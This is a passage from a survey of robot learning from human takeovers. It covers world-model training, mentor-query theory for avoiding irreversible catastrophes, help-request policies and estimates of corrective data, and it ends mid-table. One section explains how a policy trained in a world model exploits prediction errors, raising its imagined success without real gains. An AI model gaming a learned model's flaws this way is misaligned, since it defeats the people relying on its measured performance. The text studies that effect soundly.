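The more serious limit is the assumption that every state is reversible, which fails once the peg is out of the arm's reach. Suppose a cycle of inserting and removing the peg takes 40 seconds and one cycle in 50 knocks it off the workbench. The robot then loses the peg after about 33 minutes on average. If a person comes by every ten hours, the robot spends most of the time between visits moving an empty gripper, and all of that goes into the training data. A tray with raised edges might solve this problem. The formalism also allows the robot to request help, and PAINT, a method by Xie and colleagues, requests it when it detects that the robot is stuck.

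### Many attempts from one recorded state

A world model predicts what the robot would sense next from a recorded observation and a sequence of actions. The system can try different sequences from the same recording, so nothing has to be put back between attempts. For the jammed peg, it could predict the outcomes of a lift, a twist and another push, all starting from the camera images at 12 seconds. Unlike a simulator, however, a world model starts from an observation rather than the full state, so the recording may not determine how hard the peg presses on the rim.

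In *Physical Canvas*, Xing, Zheng and colleagues (2026) try to supply some of that missing information with touch. Their robot has two arms, three cameras and four fingertip sensors. The sensors photograph a soft surface from the inside and track 700 markers on it as it deforms. The world model began as a general video generator with 5 billion parameters. The researchers combine the camera views, touch images, marker movements and a coloured pattern that shows whether the task is complete into one large picture, and the generator learns to predict how that picture changes. It receives planned actions as drawings of where the arms will be.

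The model predicts eight frames at a time, which cover 0.8 seconds, and uses the last one as the start of the next prediction. A policy chooses actions by looking at the predicted images, much as it would on the real robot. Xing and colleagues then train the policy with GRPO:

1. They take one real observation from after a reset and let the policy produce eight imagined attempts from it.
2. A separate network looks at the final predicted camera images and decides whether each attempt succeeded.
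3. GRPO then compares the eight attempts, each with a reward of 1 or 0. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, the method drops the group because there is nothing to compare.

One update uses 512 imagined attempts from 64 starting observations. The same number of physical attempts at the peg task would take more than four hours. In principle, the imagined attempts could start from the moment of a takeover, but in these experiments they started after resets.

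This approach still requires physical trials, because the world model had to be trained on 3,805 real attempts, roughly 1,000 for each of four tasks. Xing and colleagues wanted these to include failures, such as missed grasps and objects released too early, so that the model would also predict what happens when a policy does badly. A team would have to accept those failures on the real robot first. This requirement is awkward when the harm is irreparable, since a model trained without examples of teacups breaking has little basis for predicting that one will break.

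Training on imagined attempts also can't help a policy that never succeeds. Over 99% of groups of attempts contain both successes and failures if the policy succeeds half the time, but only about 8% do if it succeeds once in a hundred attempts. The weaker of the two policies in the experiments failed every real attempt at placing a test tube and at turning a Rubik's Cube, both before and after training. Probably nearly all its groups contained only failures and went unused. In a takeover, a person can demonstrate the success that the policy's own attempts lack.

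### When the predicted contact is wrong

The main objection to world models is that their predictions can look right but be wrong about contact. Xing and colleagues give the example of an object that slips from the gripper while the predicted touch images show a steady grip.

Their measurements show that this is still a weakness. They compared the periods of contact at each fingertip sensor with the predicted periods. On a scale where 1 means that every period has a match and there are no false ones, the final model scored 0.45. When periods matched, the predicted start of contact was off by an average of 0.66 seconds, the time taken by six or seven commands. Extra training to make vision and touch agree improved the timing and most other measures of touch, but slightly lowered the matching score.

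Training a policy in the model can make such errors worse, because the policy gets rewarded for finding them. If pushing a tilted peg never works in reality but the model shows it sliding in once in eight attempts, GRPO gives that false success a score of about +2.6 and each correct failure about −0.4. The wrong prediction therefore influences the policy more than any single correct one. The updated policy pushes more, and if the model keeps making the same error, the policy's success rate rises in the model but not in reality. Luo, Bai and colleagues add that a more accurate world model can produce less useful training data, so measuring prediction error is not enough.

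Xing and colleagues checked their model against the real robot in two ways. First, they ran three kinds of policy both in the model and on the robot, and compared the success rates over nine batches per task. The average correlation was 0.60 when the model wasn't trained on task outcomes, and 0.89 when it was. This is encouraging, but the three kinds of policy differed greatly in quality, and a model can achieve a high correlation just by ranking them correctly. Training depends on predicting whether a small change to one policy is an improvement, which is harder.

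The second check is more direct. After training entirely in the model, the stronger policy, a VLA called π0.5, had these success rates on the real robot:

| Task | Before | After training in the basic model | After training in the improved model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placing a test tube | 50.0% | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| Unscrewing a bottle cap | 88.3% | 90.0% | 86.6% |
| Separating and sorting blocks | 46.6% | 56.6% | 63.3% |
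| Turning a Rubik's Cube | 51.6% | 63.3% | 73.3% |
| Average | 59.1% | 67.5% | 70.8% |

The improved model has extra training to keep the scene, the sense of touch and the task outcome consistent. The percentages are averages of three runs and are consistent with 20 attempts per run. If each run did have 20 attempts, the total gain of 11.7 points is nearly three standard errors, but the 3.3-point difference between the two models could easily be due to chance.

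So the policy benefited from imagined practice despite errors in the world model. The result doesn't show that the world model was the best use of the data, because Xing and colleagues did not compare it with training the policy directly on the 3,805 real attempts, for instance with RECAP. Those attempts include many failures and successes in similar states, which is what a value function needs.

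### Predicting one step and the next takeover

One way to limit prediction errors is to predict only a short way ahead. In *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?*, Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained an arm with a 16-joint hand while an operator watched and took over by pressing a pedal. They found that predicting several steps ahead accumulated errors without improving the learning targets, so their system, WHIRL, predicts only one step. This gives up most of what state restoration offers, but the system can still evaluate actions the robot didn't take in states it reached.

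WHIRL's model takes a list of 256 numbers that summarises the observation and predicts the next such list, rather than an image. It also predicts the reward, whether the episode will end, and whether the person will have control at the next step. This last prediction is trained on the pedal signal, so the system in effect learns to recognise states that lead to takeovers, and it can apply this to actions nobody has interrupted yet.

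WHIRL leaves an imitation policy unchanged and trains a residual policy to adjust it. Part of the residual policy's training favours actions with a high value of

predicted reward − P(episode ends) − 0.4 × P(takeover) − u

Here u measures how much five copies of the prediction network disagree. If pushing the peg has a 90% chance of leading to a takeover and lifting has a 10% chance, this lowers the push by 0.32 relative to the lift. The system also multiplies the whole expression by a weight that falls as disagreement rises:

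weight = σ( (0.03 − u) / 0.01 )

The weight falls from 0.88 at u = 0.01 to 0.12 at u = 0.05, so the policy learns little from predictions on which the copies disagree. This weighting makes an error harder for the policy to exploit, but gives no protection if all five copies are wrong in the same way.

RLIF also learns to avoid takeovers, but uses them as the reward. Yin and colleagues keep the takeover prediction out of both the reward and the value function. They argue that the prediction reflects the operator's habits as well as real danger, and that a value function would spread the influence of those habits back to earlier actions. An overcautious operator can still bias the policy, but only through the one-step term.

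On five real tasks, WHIRL succeeded in 122 of 130 attempts without human help, compared with 93 of 130 for a similar system that had no world model. In the drawer task, the operator's share of control at the end of training fell from 11.3% to 1.8%. When Yin and colleagues removed only the takeover term on two of the tasks, the robot took longer to reach the point where it hardly needed help. This suggests that the takeover term contributes something beyond the rest of the model.

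However, each method was trained only once per task, and the one operator knew which method was running. The operator also followed an unusually strict rule, taking over only when the robot was about to leave its workspace, had dropped the object or was visibly losing its grip. Takeovers in ordinary work are less consistent and would probably be harder to predict.

### Keeping a person between the model and the final policy

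A team can also use imagined rollouts to guide what the robot tries, then train the final policy on real attempts with human corrections. *HIER* (2026) uses two copies of a VLA. It starts from a few demonstrations, which it also uses to adapt a pretrained world model. The deployment copy generates imagined rollouts in the world model, and the exploration copy trains on them. The exploration copy then runs on a real arm, with a person taking over occasionally. These attempts, including the corrections, pass through a preference-based filter and then train the deployment copy, which becomes the final policy.

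If the world model wrongly shows a tilted peg sliding in, the exploration copy may learn to push. On the real robot, the peg jams and the person corrects the robot, so the final policy trains on the correction and not on the imagined success. But somebody has to supervise a robot that may have learned the wrong actions, which brings back the risk of unrecoverable states and irreparable harm.

*HIER* reports success rates of nearly 100% on several tasks, more than 50% better than fine-tuning on the demonstrations alone. The robot also finished some tasks faster than the people who had demonstrated them. Removing parts of the method showed that both the imagined variety and the human corrections helped the robot explore and recover by itself.

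WHIRL also collects its human corrections on the real robot. Yin and colleagues contrast this with another system, Hi-WM, in which the operator takes over inside the world model. The operator could then correct the same imagined jam in several ways, but each correction would be only as good as the model's prediction of how the peg responds.

### Correcting a plan before a robot executes it

A person can also imagine the rollout, as in *RoboPocket* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which mounts a phone on a handheld copy of the robot's gripper. The phone sends its camera image to a server, which runs the policy and returns the path the policy would take. The screen shows this path as a row of virtual coins over the real scene. The user moves the gripper along the path while it looks right and demonstrates a better movement where it looks wrong. The server keeps retraining the policy, so the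 user sees the updated policy's path within minutes.

These corrections are more like new demonstrations, in which the person uses a preview of the policy's plan to decide what to demonstrate. They aren't takeovers, because no robot is running. The person moves real objects with a handheld gripper, but no robot executes the policy's plan, so a bad plan can't get a robot stuck or make it break anything during data collection. PHIL's headset shows operators a similar preview, but a real robot executes the plan until they step in.

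On a block-sorting task, Fang, Chen and colleagues started with 100 demonstrations and added 50 corrections made with the phone. The policy scored 0.91 over 20 attempts on the real robot, compared with 0.88 when people corrected a running robot instead. The scores are too close to show which method trains a better policy, but a correction averaged 55.7 seconds with the phone and 91.5 seconds with the robot. In a separate test, letting users request a new prediction at any time, so that they could look for situations the policy handled badly, reduced the time per useful correction from 75.7 to 39.1 seconds.

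Seeing the current plan may also prevent unhelpful corrections. In towel folding, the policy's score fell from 0.73 to 0.50 when an expert recorded corrections after watching videos of the robot's failures. With the phone, the score rose to 0.88.

A row of coins shows where the gripper would go, but Fang, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that such a display can't reliably reveal failures that depend on force, friction or how much things give way. They also don't claim DAgger's guarantee, because a person's hand moves differently from a robot's arm, so the states are not quite those the robot would reach. A further obstacle for the peg is that the phone's estimate of its own position was off by an average of 2.8 millimetres, more than the policy's original mistake of stopping one millimetre too far left.

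## Asking for help before a mistake that cannot be repaired

Most of the methods so far need failures to learn from. A robot can jam a peg 20 times while it learns, but this approach is unacceptable when each failure could injure someone. The robot could instead ask a person what to do before it acts. A small body of theory examines when this can work, and a few practical systems try something similar.

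### Heaven or Hell

Plaut and colleagues start from an example they call the "Heaven or Hell" problem. A learner has two actions and has tried neither. One leads to high reward forever, the other leads to low reward forever, and neither can be undone. A mobile robot would face this problem in front of two identical doors if one led to the storeroom where it is supposed to work and the other to a staircase that would wreck it.

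No learning algorithm can guarantee success here. Suppose the robot picks the left door with probability p. If somebody swaps the rooms behind the doors, the robot still has the same information, so it still picks left with probability p. It therefore succeeds with probability p in one building and 1 − p in the other, and the smaller of these is at most one half. Learning from the result doesn't help, because the robot gets only one try. A robot that stays in the corridor avoids the stairs but never does any work.

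Most theory avoids the problem by assuming that the learner gets resets or can always recover on its own. Plaut and colleagues point out that judging the learner only on the states it has reached also avoids the problem, though less obviously. By that standard, a robot lying broken at the bottom of the stairs is performing perfectly, since no action there is better than any other. They instead compare the learner with a person who starts from the same state and makes their own choices throughout. The difference in expected total reward is the learner's *regret*. If work earns 1 per step and lying broken earns 0, a robot that takes the stairs when the person would have chosen the storeroom has a regret of nearly 1 per step from then on.

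### What a mentor adds

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024), the learner can query a *mentor*, who shows what they would do in the current state. For a robot, each query is a one-step takeover that the robot initiates. The learner never observes how dangerous its actions were, so the mentor's answers are its only feedback.

The payoff for each step is the probability of getting through it without a catastrophe, which here means irreparable harm of any size. Multiplying these payoffs gives the chance of getting through the whole run without one. A robot that is 99.99% safe at each step has only a 37% chance of getting through 10,000 steps. The gap between the learner's and the mentor's chances over the whole run should therefore shrink to zero as the planned number of steps, T, grows. The share of steps on which the learner asks for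 help should also shrink to zero, so that it eventually works without help.

An answer is worth more than one step only if it carries over to similar states. The papers call this *local generalization*. If μ(s, a) is the chance of avoiding catastrophe and π_m is the mentor's policy, then for any two states s and s′

|μ(s, π_m(s)) − μ(s, π_m(s′))| ≤ L × (distance between s and s′)

where L is a constant. Suppose the mentor has shown what to do with a pan of hot oil tilted by 5 degrees, the pan is now tilted by 6, and L is 0.001 per degree. Reusing the old answer then adds at most 0.1 percentage points to the risk.

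The later paper by Plaut and colleagues gives a general form of the query rule:

1. An ordinary learning algorithm proposes an action.
2. The robot finds the nearest stored state in which the mentor chose that same action.
3. If the distance is more than a threshold ε, the robot asks, carries out the mentor's action and stores the answer.
4. Otherwise, it carries out the proposed action.
5. At random steps, it also asks the mentor in order to train the algorithm that makes the proposals.

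Because of the second step, a state close to one where the mentor said "stop" does not count as familiar if the robot is about to pour.

### Why both regret and queries fall behind

The proof limits how often the robot is wrong and how much each error can cost. Let n be the number of dimensions of the state, meaning how many numbers describe it. Leaving out constants and logarithms, and with one dimension and a million steps, the calculation goes like this:

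- The robot asks at random about T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) times, or 32,000 times.
- With that much training, the algorithm proposes something other than the mentor's action about T^(1/(2n+2)) times, or 32 times.
- The threshold ε is T^(−1/(n+1)), or 0.001, so each wrong action adds at most 0.001 × L to the risk.
- The total added risk is about T^(−1/(2n+2)), or 3%.
- A catastrophe can cost at most T steps of reward, so the regret is about T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), or 32,000.

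Questions about unfamiliar states add only about 1,000 queries in this case. Since the exponent is below 1, both the queries and the regret shrink as a share of T as T grows. The 2024 paper had already shown that a learner could avoid catastrophe this way, though with a weaker bound on queries (100,000 in the same example). The later paper's main advance is to cover reward as well, since a robot can be safe without completing any tasks.

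### When a few questions are not enough

Local generalization alone does not guarantee success. Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that if the mentor's behaviour can be arbitrarily complicated, any learner that queries the mentor on a vanishing share of its steps will, in some cases, almost certainly cause a catastrophe. This holds even when the state is a single number between 0 and 1 and the mentor is perfectly safe.

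The construction divides the line from 0 to 1 into many equal sections. Each section has one safe action and one slightly risky one, and which action is safe varies between sections without a pattern. The risk is highest in the middle of a section and falls to zero at its edges, so an answer in one section gives no information about the next.

Suppose there are 10,000 sections, L is 1 and the robot takes a million steps. With 1,000 questions, it can learn the safe action in at most a tenth of the sections. In the rest it has to guess, so it takes the risky action about 450,000 times. Each adds an average risk of 0.0025%, so the chance of surviving all of them is about 1 in 77,000.

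The positive result therefore also requires the mentor's policy to belong to a known class that is simple enough to learn. "Pour if the pan is tilted by less than some angle, otherwise stop" is simple enough because a few answers narrow down the angle, but a rule that switches between pouring and stopping at 10,000 different angles is too complex. The more realistic of the two versions of this condition also requires that the states not be concentrated on a few points chosen to make the learner err.

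### Too many dimensions for a camera

The exponent (2n+1)/(2n+2) approaches 1 quickly as states become more complex. The table shows the result for a million steps, or about 28 hours at ten commands a second.

| What describes the state | n | Queries, ignoring constants | Mentor's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One number, such as an angle | 1 | 32,000 | 53 minutes |
| Position and orientation of one object | 6 | 370,000 | 10 hours |
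| Ten numbers | 10 | 530,000 | 15 hours |
| The 256-number summary used in WHIRL | 256 | 970,000 | 27 hours |
| A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels | 150,528 | Nearly 1,000,000 | 28 hours |

The bound on regret grows in the same way. With ten dimensions, the robot would need 10^22 steps before it was asking for help on only 10% of them, which would take more than 30 trillion years at ten commands a second. If a robot works directly from camera images, the guarantee allows it to ask for help at almost every step.

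These figures come from a worst-case upper bound, so they are not forecasts, and the omitted constants could move them in either direction. The relevant n also need not be the number of pixels, because the theory only requires some description of the state that satisfies local generalization and in which the robot can measure distances. A robot at a workbench probably sees a tiny fraction of all possible images, and it normally starts with demonstrations, whereas the learner in the theory starts with nothing. Plaut and colleagues expect that initial data could improve the bounds considerably, but they also say that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use.

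Irreversibility may not cause the large exponent. According to Plaut and colleagues, Ortner and Ryabko obtained the same exponent in 2012 for learners that can recover from every error. The difficulty comes from having to cover a high-dimensional space with examples.

### Whether help comes in time

In the theory, the mentor answers before the robot acts, and nothing changes while the robot waits. A real robot can wait while holding a peg above a hole, but not while a pan is sliding out of its gripper. Since a person may need a couple of seconds to react, the robot has to ask while it is still safe to pause.

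People usually take over only after the robot has stopped making progress, so records of ordinary takeovers contain few examples of what to do one step before an accident. The mentor in the theory provides those examples.

Automatic monitors could raise the alarm sooner. *ReAP* (2026) checks each action chunk that a VLA proposes before the robot executes it, which takes 81 milliseconds including the VLA's own computation. On three real tasks (folding cloth, stacking plates and picking up cubes), its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of normal cases left alone, was about 0.80. If both shares were 80% and 5 in 100 attempts were heading for failure, the monitor would catch 4 of the 5 and interrupt 19 attempts that were going well. The experiment recorded the alarms without acting on them, so it did not test whether they would prevent failures.

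*AEGIS* (2026) makes this distinction explicit and notes that several well-known failure detectors do nothing to recover the task. *RESCUE* (2026) measures it for VLAs by comparing when a failure stops being recoverable with when monitors raise the alarm. The cut-off depends on the kind of help, since a person at the controls may save a situation that an automatic retry can't. *RESCUE* also calculates whether acting on the alarms reduces the expected cost of completing the task, given how common failures are and what each intervention costs. Even an accurate monitor can fail to reduce that cost if its alarms come too late or if too many are false. Applying this calculation to irreparable harm would first require someone to assign the harm a cost.

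### Whether the mentor is safe and available

The guarantee is relative to the mentor, so a learner with a careless mentor may be almost as dangerous as the mentor. Plaut, Zhu and Russell say that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to abandon an application if nobody can fill that role. Takeovers often set the robot back in the study by Teegavarapu and colleagues, so real operators may not be that safe. Although a setback is not an injury, it suggests that people can misjudge an unfamiliar state when they have to act quickly.

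There may also be nobody to ask. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, replace the mentor with the option to *abstain*, which always earns 0. The agent can instead *commit* to an existing policy, which can earn at most 1 but can lose any amount. The policy works well in familiar situations, and its reward changes only gradually as situations become less familiar. The algorithm sets a trusted region around the familiar situations and abstains outside it. Inside the region, it commits unless the evidence so far shows that committing is harmful.

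Liaw and Plaut also prove that a learner that always commits on its first step can have infinite expected regret if very unfamiliar situations are common enough. They prove too that if every situation is far from familiar, no learner can do well in general, because abstaining gives no information about what committing would have done. As in the setting with a mentor, the bound gets much worse as the number of dimensions grows.

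A robot can't always abstain safely. Standing still is usually harmless before it picks up a pan of hot oil, but is much more dangerous while it holds the pan over somebody's hand. If a design relies on abstaining, someone has to work out in advance how the robot can stop safely at each stage of the task.

### Whether the robot can tell that a state is unfamiliar

The query rule needs an exact measure of the distance between states. Plaut and colleagues compare this to a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which does not exist. Using a camera makes the problem harder, because a full pan and an empty one may look alike from the side. The robot would then treat a dangerous state as familiar. Mistaking a familiar state for an unfamiliar one is also common, as the false alarms in Tang and Zhi's tests showed.

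A robot that asks for help in every unfamiliar state would ask unnecessarily often, even if it detected novelty perfectly, because most unfamiliar states are harmless. A new tablecloth, for example, rarely turns a small error into an injury. ThriftyDAgger's risk score does not fully solve this problem, because it does not distinguish failures that can be repaired from those that cannot.

Some evidence suggests that imperfect measures can help a robot decide when to ask for help. Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019), in *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, trained agents in a few simulated environments and tested them in new ones. In simple grid worlds, averaging several networks and blocking actions that a classifier rated as dangerous greatly reduced catastrophes. Similar methods did not reduce them significantly in CoinRun, a more complex video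 game, but disagreement among the networks helped predict whether a catastrophe would follow within a few steps. A person might have been able to use this warning to prevent the catastrophe, even though the agents could not.

### PAINT asks when the robot is stuck

PAINT, a three-part method by Xie and colleagues, avoids the problem of measuring novelty by checking whether the robot could still get back to useful work from its current state. This is the formal sense of reversibility from the earlier section on irreversible states.

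The first produces labels with little human effort. A stuck robot stays stuck until somebody helps, so each stretch between resets has at most one point where recoverable states end and unrecoverable ones begin. A person can find that point by binary search. Suppose the arm knocks the peg off the workbench at command 130 out of 200. The person looks at command 100, where the peg is still there, then at 150, where it is gone, then at 125, and so on. Eight answers are enough to label all 200 states, and 17 are enough for a stretch of 100,000 commands.

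The second part is a penalty. Any action that leads to an unrecoverable state gets the value

(R_min − ε) / (1 − γ)

where R_min is the lowest reward in the task, γ is the discount and ε is now a small positive number that sets the size of the penalty. With R_min = 0, ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, this value is −10. It is what the robot would get if it received slightly less than the worst reward at every step for ever. If actions have predictable results, every action that leads to an unrecoverable state is then worth less than every action that doesn't.

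A classifier trained on the labels estimates whether the current state is recoverable. When its estimate falls below 0.5, the robot calls a person, who resets the scene and labels the latest stretch. While it waits, the robot can move randomly to collect more examples of stuck states. This made learning more efficient in a simulated maze, but it would be unsafe for a real arm to move randomly while a person approaches.

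In simulation, PAINT used an average of 80 resets to learn to move a mug around a table and 124 to learn peg insertion. This is about 100 interventions in 3 million steps, up to 15 times fewer than earlier methods needed. At ten commands a second, 3 million steps would take about 83 hours. PAINT needed many more labels than resets, about 1,000 for the mug task and 2,100 for the peg task. Requests became rarer as training went on. MEDAL, which has no rule for requesting help, used only 10 resets on these tasks but made little progress, so a low number of interventions doesn't by itself show that a method works well.

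PAINT's intervention count is not directly comparable with the theory's hundreds of thousands of queries, partly because PAINT allows the mistakes. The robot asks for help after it has knocked the peg off the table, and the classifier needs examples of such falls to recognise them. This approach suits unrecoverable states, which a person can repair, but not irreparable harm, because the reset that PAINT requests would not undo the damage and each label would require an accident.

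Xie and colleagues warn that if unrecoverable states first appear late in training, the classifier may mistake them for recoverable ones, and the robot may then stay stuck for a long time before asking for help. They prove a limit on how much classifier errors can reduce performance, but the limit is loose. With rewards between 0 and 1, a discount of 0.99 and an error of 0.01 in the classifier's estimates, it allows a loss of at least 200, although the highest possible total is 100. They tested PAINT only in simulation and left real robots to future work.

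### Comparing ways to decide when to ask

Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, built a benchmark for a problem they call Yield and Request Control, in which a rule decides at every step whether a novice policy or an expert controls the robot. The novice has mastered easy versions of the tasks and then faces harder ones. The rule has to be ready before the expert is available, much as a company might have to set a robot's rule for requesting help before anyone has supervised the robot in a new building.

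Each step of expert control carries a penalty equal to a fraction α of the average reward per step, and the benchmark averages the results over many values of α. Danesh and colleagues choose a rule without access to the expert by simulating the later situation: a deliberately undertrained policy stands in for the novice, and the real novice for the expert.

They compared 23 methods in 19 simulated environments, including video games and five robot manipulation tasks. No method was best in more than three environments. Asking for help at random, with a well-chosen probability, was among the most successful methods. In 10 of the 19 environments, simple scores of the novice's confidence in its action did significantly better than Deep SVDD, a method that learns a boundary around familiar inputs and flags anything outside it. Deep SVDD is the closest of these methods to the theory's query rule,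 so that rule might not work well with real detectors.

Better timing could still have improved the results considerably. A rule trained with the expert on the harder tasks, which the other methods could not use, did substantially better in 10 environments. But asking at random probably wouldn't work as well for preventing irreparable harm. The benchmark measures lost reward over many episodes, and an expert who takes over at random can make up for some of the novice's mistakes. If a single step would cause an injury, asking at a random 10% of steps prevents it only 10% of the time. The experts were also programs that answered immediately and at a fixed cost.

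### Tests on real robots

*Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026) tested a learned policy for requesting help with people and a real robot. Twenty participants each supervised a four-legged Spot robot while it explored an outdoor area, and could place waypoints to guide it when it got stuck. They also had to check the robot's object detections, so they couldn't watch it all the time. Each person completed three ten-minute sessions: one without alerts, one with alerts from a fixed rule and one with alerts from the learned policy. The fixed rule triggered an alert when the robot had barely moved for 12 seconds or had explored nothing new for 10 seconds.

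The policy was trained on simulated missions. Its network learned to predict the value of asking, how much progress the robot would make alone, and how much a person's help would add. The last two predictions address a gap in the theory, which doesn't consider that a robot has little reason to ask if the person can't improve matters.

| Average per session | No alerts | Fixed rule | Learned policy |
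|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored | 569 m² | 596 m² | 678 m² |
| Alerts | None | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts followed by an intervention and progress | None | 47% | 63% |
| Time from alert to useful exploration | None | 14.0 s | 11.0 s |

The gain in explored area is the clearest result. The difference in recovery time could be due to chance. Even with the learned policy, more than a third of the alerts did not lead to a helpful intervention, and Jiang and colleagues note that real users may respond to alerts late or ignore them.

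Progress after an alert doesn't prove that the person's help caused it, because the robot might have freed itself. To check this, the researchers replayed 40 states in the simulator under closely matched conditions, once with help and once without. Help added 7.7 m² of exploration on average. They could not make this comparison in the field trial because they could not restore earlier states there.

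An average of 11 seconds between alert and recovery is acceptable for a robot stuck in a narrow passage but far too long for one about to drop something on somebody. Other real-robot systems also focus on failures that leave time for help. In *On-Demand Human Assistance for Task Continuation under Physical Action Failures* (2026), a mobile robot with an arm clears rubbish in a mock home and asks a remote operator for help after an action has failed. If the robots collide, the developers restore them and return them to their starting positions. *ARMADA* (2025) uses an automatic failure detector so that one person can share control of several robots without watching them constantly.

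These experiments support asking for help as a way to save time and attention. They don't measure whether it prevents irreparable harm, and a direct test would be slow. To show with 95% confidence that a robot causes harm in fewer than 1 in 10,000 attempts, a team would need about 30,000 attempts in a row without harm. At 30 seconds each, including resets, that is 250 hours, and the result might no longer hold each time the policy is retrained.

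## How much corrective data deployment yields

A robot that learns from takeovers can learn only as fast as they happen, and a deployed robot spends most of its time working normally or waiting. The supply of corrections from one robot is a product of five numbers:

seconds of correction = H × u × f × c × d

- H is the number of hours the robot is available.
- u is the share of those hours in which it is attempting the task.
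- f is the number of failures per hour of attempts.
- c is the share of failures in which a person takes over in time.
- d is the number of seconds of usable correction per takeover.

Collecting this data also takes human time. Somebody may have to watch for all H hours, and most attempts also need a reset and a label for the outcome.

*Learning from Fleet Experience* (Yu, Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) provides a realistic value for u. In the study, 96 two-armed robots packed phones and accessories into boxes for about seven hours. On average, 65 robots were moving at any time, so u was 0.68. Faults took up only 1.3% of robot time. Most of the remaining idle time went on resets and other pauses, which works out at about 75 seconds per episode.

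Suppose a robot with the same u attempts the peg task in one-minute episodes over an eight-hour shift. It works for 5.4 hours and completes about 326 episodes. If 10% of them go wrong, the operator has 33 failures to catch. An operator who catches 80% of these in time intervenes 26 times. At four seconds per intervention, eight hours of watching yields about 104 seconds of corrective data.

Not all takeover time yields usable corrections. TIDE, the system that labels action chunks by who produced them, learns corrections only from chunks of 50 consecutive actions that were all performed by the human. A takeover of n recorded frames contains n − 49 such chunks. At 30 frames a second, one four-second takeover gives 71 chunks, but two two-second takeovers give only 22 in total. Yu and colleagues also leave out the start of each takeover, when operators may hesitate or move abruptly, and skip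 training examples that the policy fits unusually badly. They acknowledge that a bad fit doesn't prove the human action was wrong, so this filter may remove some of the most informative corrections.

### What one training session produced

Gu and colleagues report that the TIDE session on the screwdriver-bit task added 41 episodes to the dataset, with 38,839 frames, or 21.6 minutes of movement. People controlled 1,432 of those frames (3.69%), or about 48 seconds.

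That is an average of 1.2 seconds per episode, less than one chunk, so the number of usable chunks depends heavily on how that time was split among takeovers. Ten takeovers of equal length would contain about 940 human chunks, and 20 would contain about 450.

TIDE draws five sixths of its training examples from deployment, and half of those from human chunks, so the 48 seconds of correction supply about 42% of all examples. It takes one training step for every five recorded frames, which makes roughly 7,800 steps, or 52 minutes of computation on eight H100 graphics processors. The whole session, including resets and training, took less than an hour, so collecting the 48 seconds of correction took up to an hour of an operator's attention.

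The hour was still more useful than ordinary teleoperation. When Gu and colleagues trained another policy on the same amount of data from new demonstrations, for the same number of training steps, it made less progress than TIDE on all four of their tasks. A person controls the robot throughout a demonstration, so takeovers required much less control time, but no less attention.

Updating the policy during the session made little difference. In a comparison condition, the researchers kept the starting policy fixed while they collected data for the same length of time, then trained it with the same method and number of steps. Progress was equal on two tasks and somewhat higher with TIDE on the other two. Over all 80 test attempts, TIDE completed four more than the fixed-policy version, too small a difference to show that either is better.

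One possible reason is that a fixed policy repeats its mistakes, which gives the operator more chances to correct them, while an updated policy makes fewer mistakes, some of them new. The experiment did not test this. The clear benefit of updating during collection is that the robot can use the improved policy within the same session.

### Better robots yield fewer corrections

If each episode lasts one minute, a robot that fails in 10% of episodes fails about once every 10 minutes of work, and one that fails in 0.1% fails about once every 17 hours. The table keeps the other assumptions of the peg example.

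| Failure rate | Takeovers per shift | Correction per shift | Watching per minute of correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 26 | 104 s | 4.6 hours |
| 1% | 2.6 | 10 s | 46 hours |
| 0.1% | 0.26 | 1 s | 460 hours |

If somebody has to watch constantly, a shift requires the same supervision time in every row. Collecting TIDE's 48 seconds of corrective data would take about half a shift at the highest failure rate and 46 shifts at the lowest.

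Each correction also raises the success rate by less. If a particular kind of jam ruins one attempt in 1,000, eliminating it adds 0.1 percentage points, and the operator may see it only once between two rounds of training.

Gu and colleagues saw the share of human control fall after the early part of their session, but caution that learning may not be the only cause, since an operator who gets used to a robot may also step in less. Yu and colleagues report a much larger drop for phone packing, from 58.4% of frames in the data that first trained the policy on takeovers to 4.5% in data collected later. For arranging flowers, the share fell from 74.6% to 2.4%.

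These figures probably don't isolate the effect of improving the policy, because the earlier data includes only successful episodes, while the later data includes failures. The later flower data can hardly be a typical sample of the improved policy's work, since 35 of the 48 episodes failed, while the policy succeeded in 98% of its tests.

### What the record leaves out

When an operator takes over, there is no way to observe whether the robot would have succeeded alone. Suppose that in 100 attempts the robot finishes 60 alone and fails 10, and operators take over in the other 30. Its success rate without help could be anywhere from 60%, if all 30 would have failed, to 90%, if none would have. Leaving those 30 out gives 60 of 70, or 86%, but this estimate is right only if the interrupted attempts were no harder than the others.

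A change in the operator can therefore look like a change in the robot. A more cautious operator takes over more often, which makes the policy appear worse, while a tired one may make it appear better. For this reason, Gu and colleagues measured performance in separate tests without takeovers. Such tests use robot time without producing corrections, and a team can't run them where a failure might injure someone.

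Discarding failed episodes distorts the data in another way. TIDE deletes episodes that failed, ran out of time or ended when the operator stopped the robot. If the peg jams 50 times, 40 lightly and 10 firmly, and the operator can free only the light jams, the dataset will contain 40 recoveries from light jams and no examples of firm ones. The policy then learns nothing about the cases where it most needs help, including which attempts to free the peg made the jam worse.

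Because of the filter, the 41 episodes and the 3.69% share cover only successful episodes, so operators may have been in control for longer than the 48 seconds. Methods that train a value function on failures, such as RECAP, can keep the failed episodes, but it remains unknown what the robot would have done if the operator had not taken over.

### More robots and shared supervisors

A larger fleet can make up for rarer failures. A hundred robots that each fail 0.1% of the time produce as many failures per hour as one robot that fails 10% of the time. But if every robot needs its own supervisor, each correction takes a hundred times as much supervision time.

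Yu and colleagues tested how well takeover training scales. They started from a policy trained on demonstrations and collected corrections with fleets of different sizes. Each robot collected data for the same length of time, so larger fleets produced more data. The table shows success rates over 120 attempts on two robots that had not taken part in training.

| Robots | Flowers | Clothes folding | Phone charging | Stool assembly | Phone packing |
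|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 35.8% | 65.0% | 15.8% | 63.3% | 1.7% |
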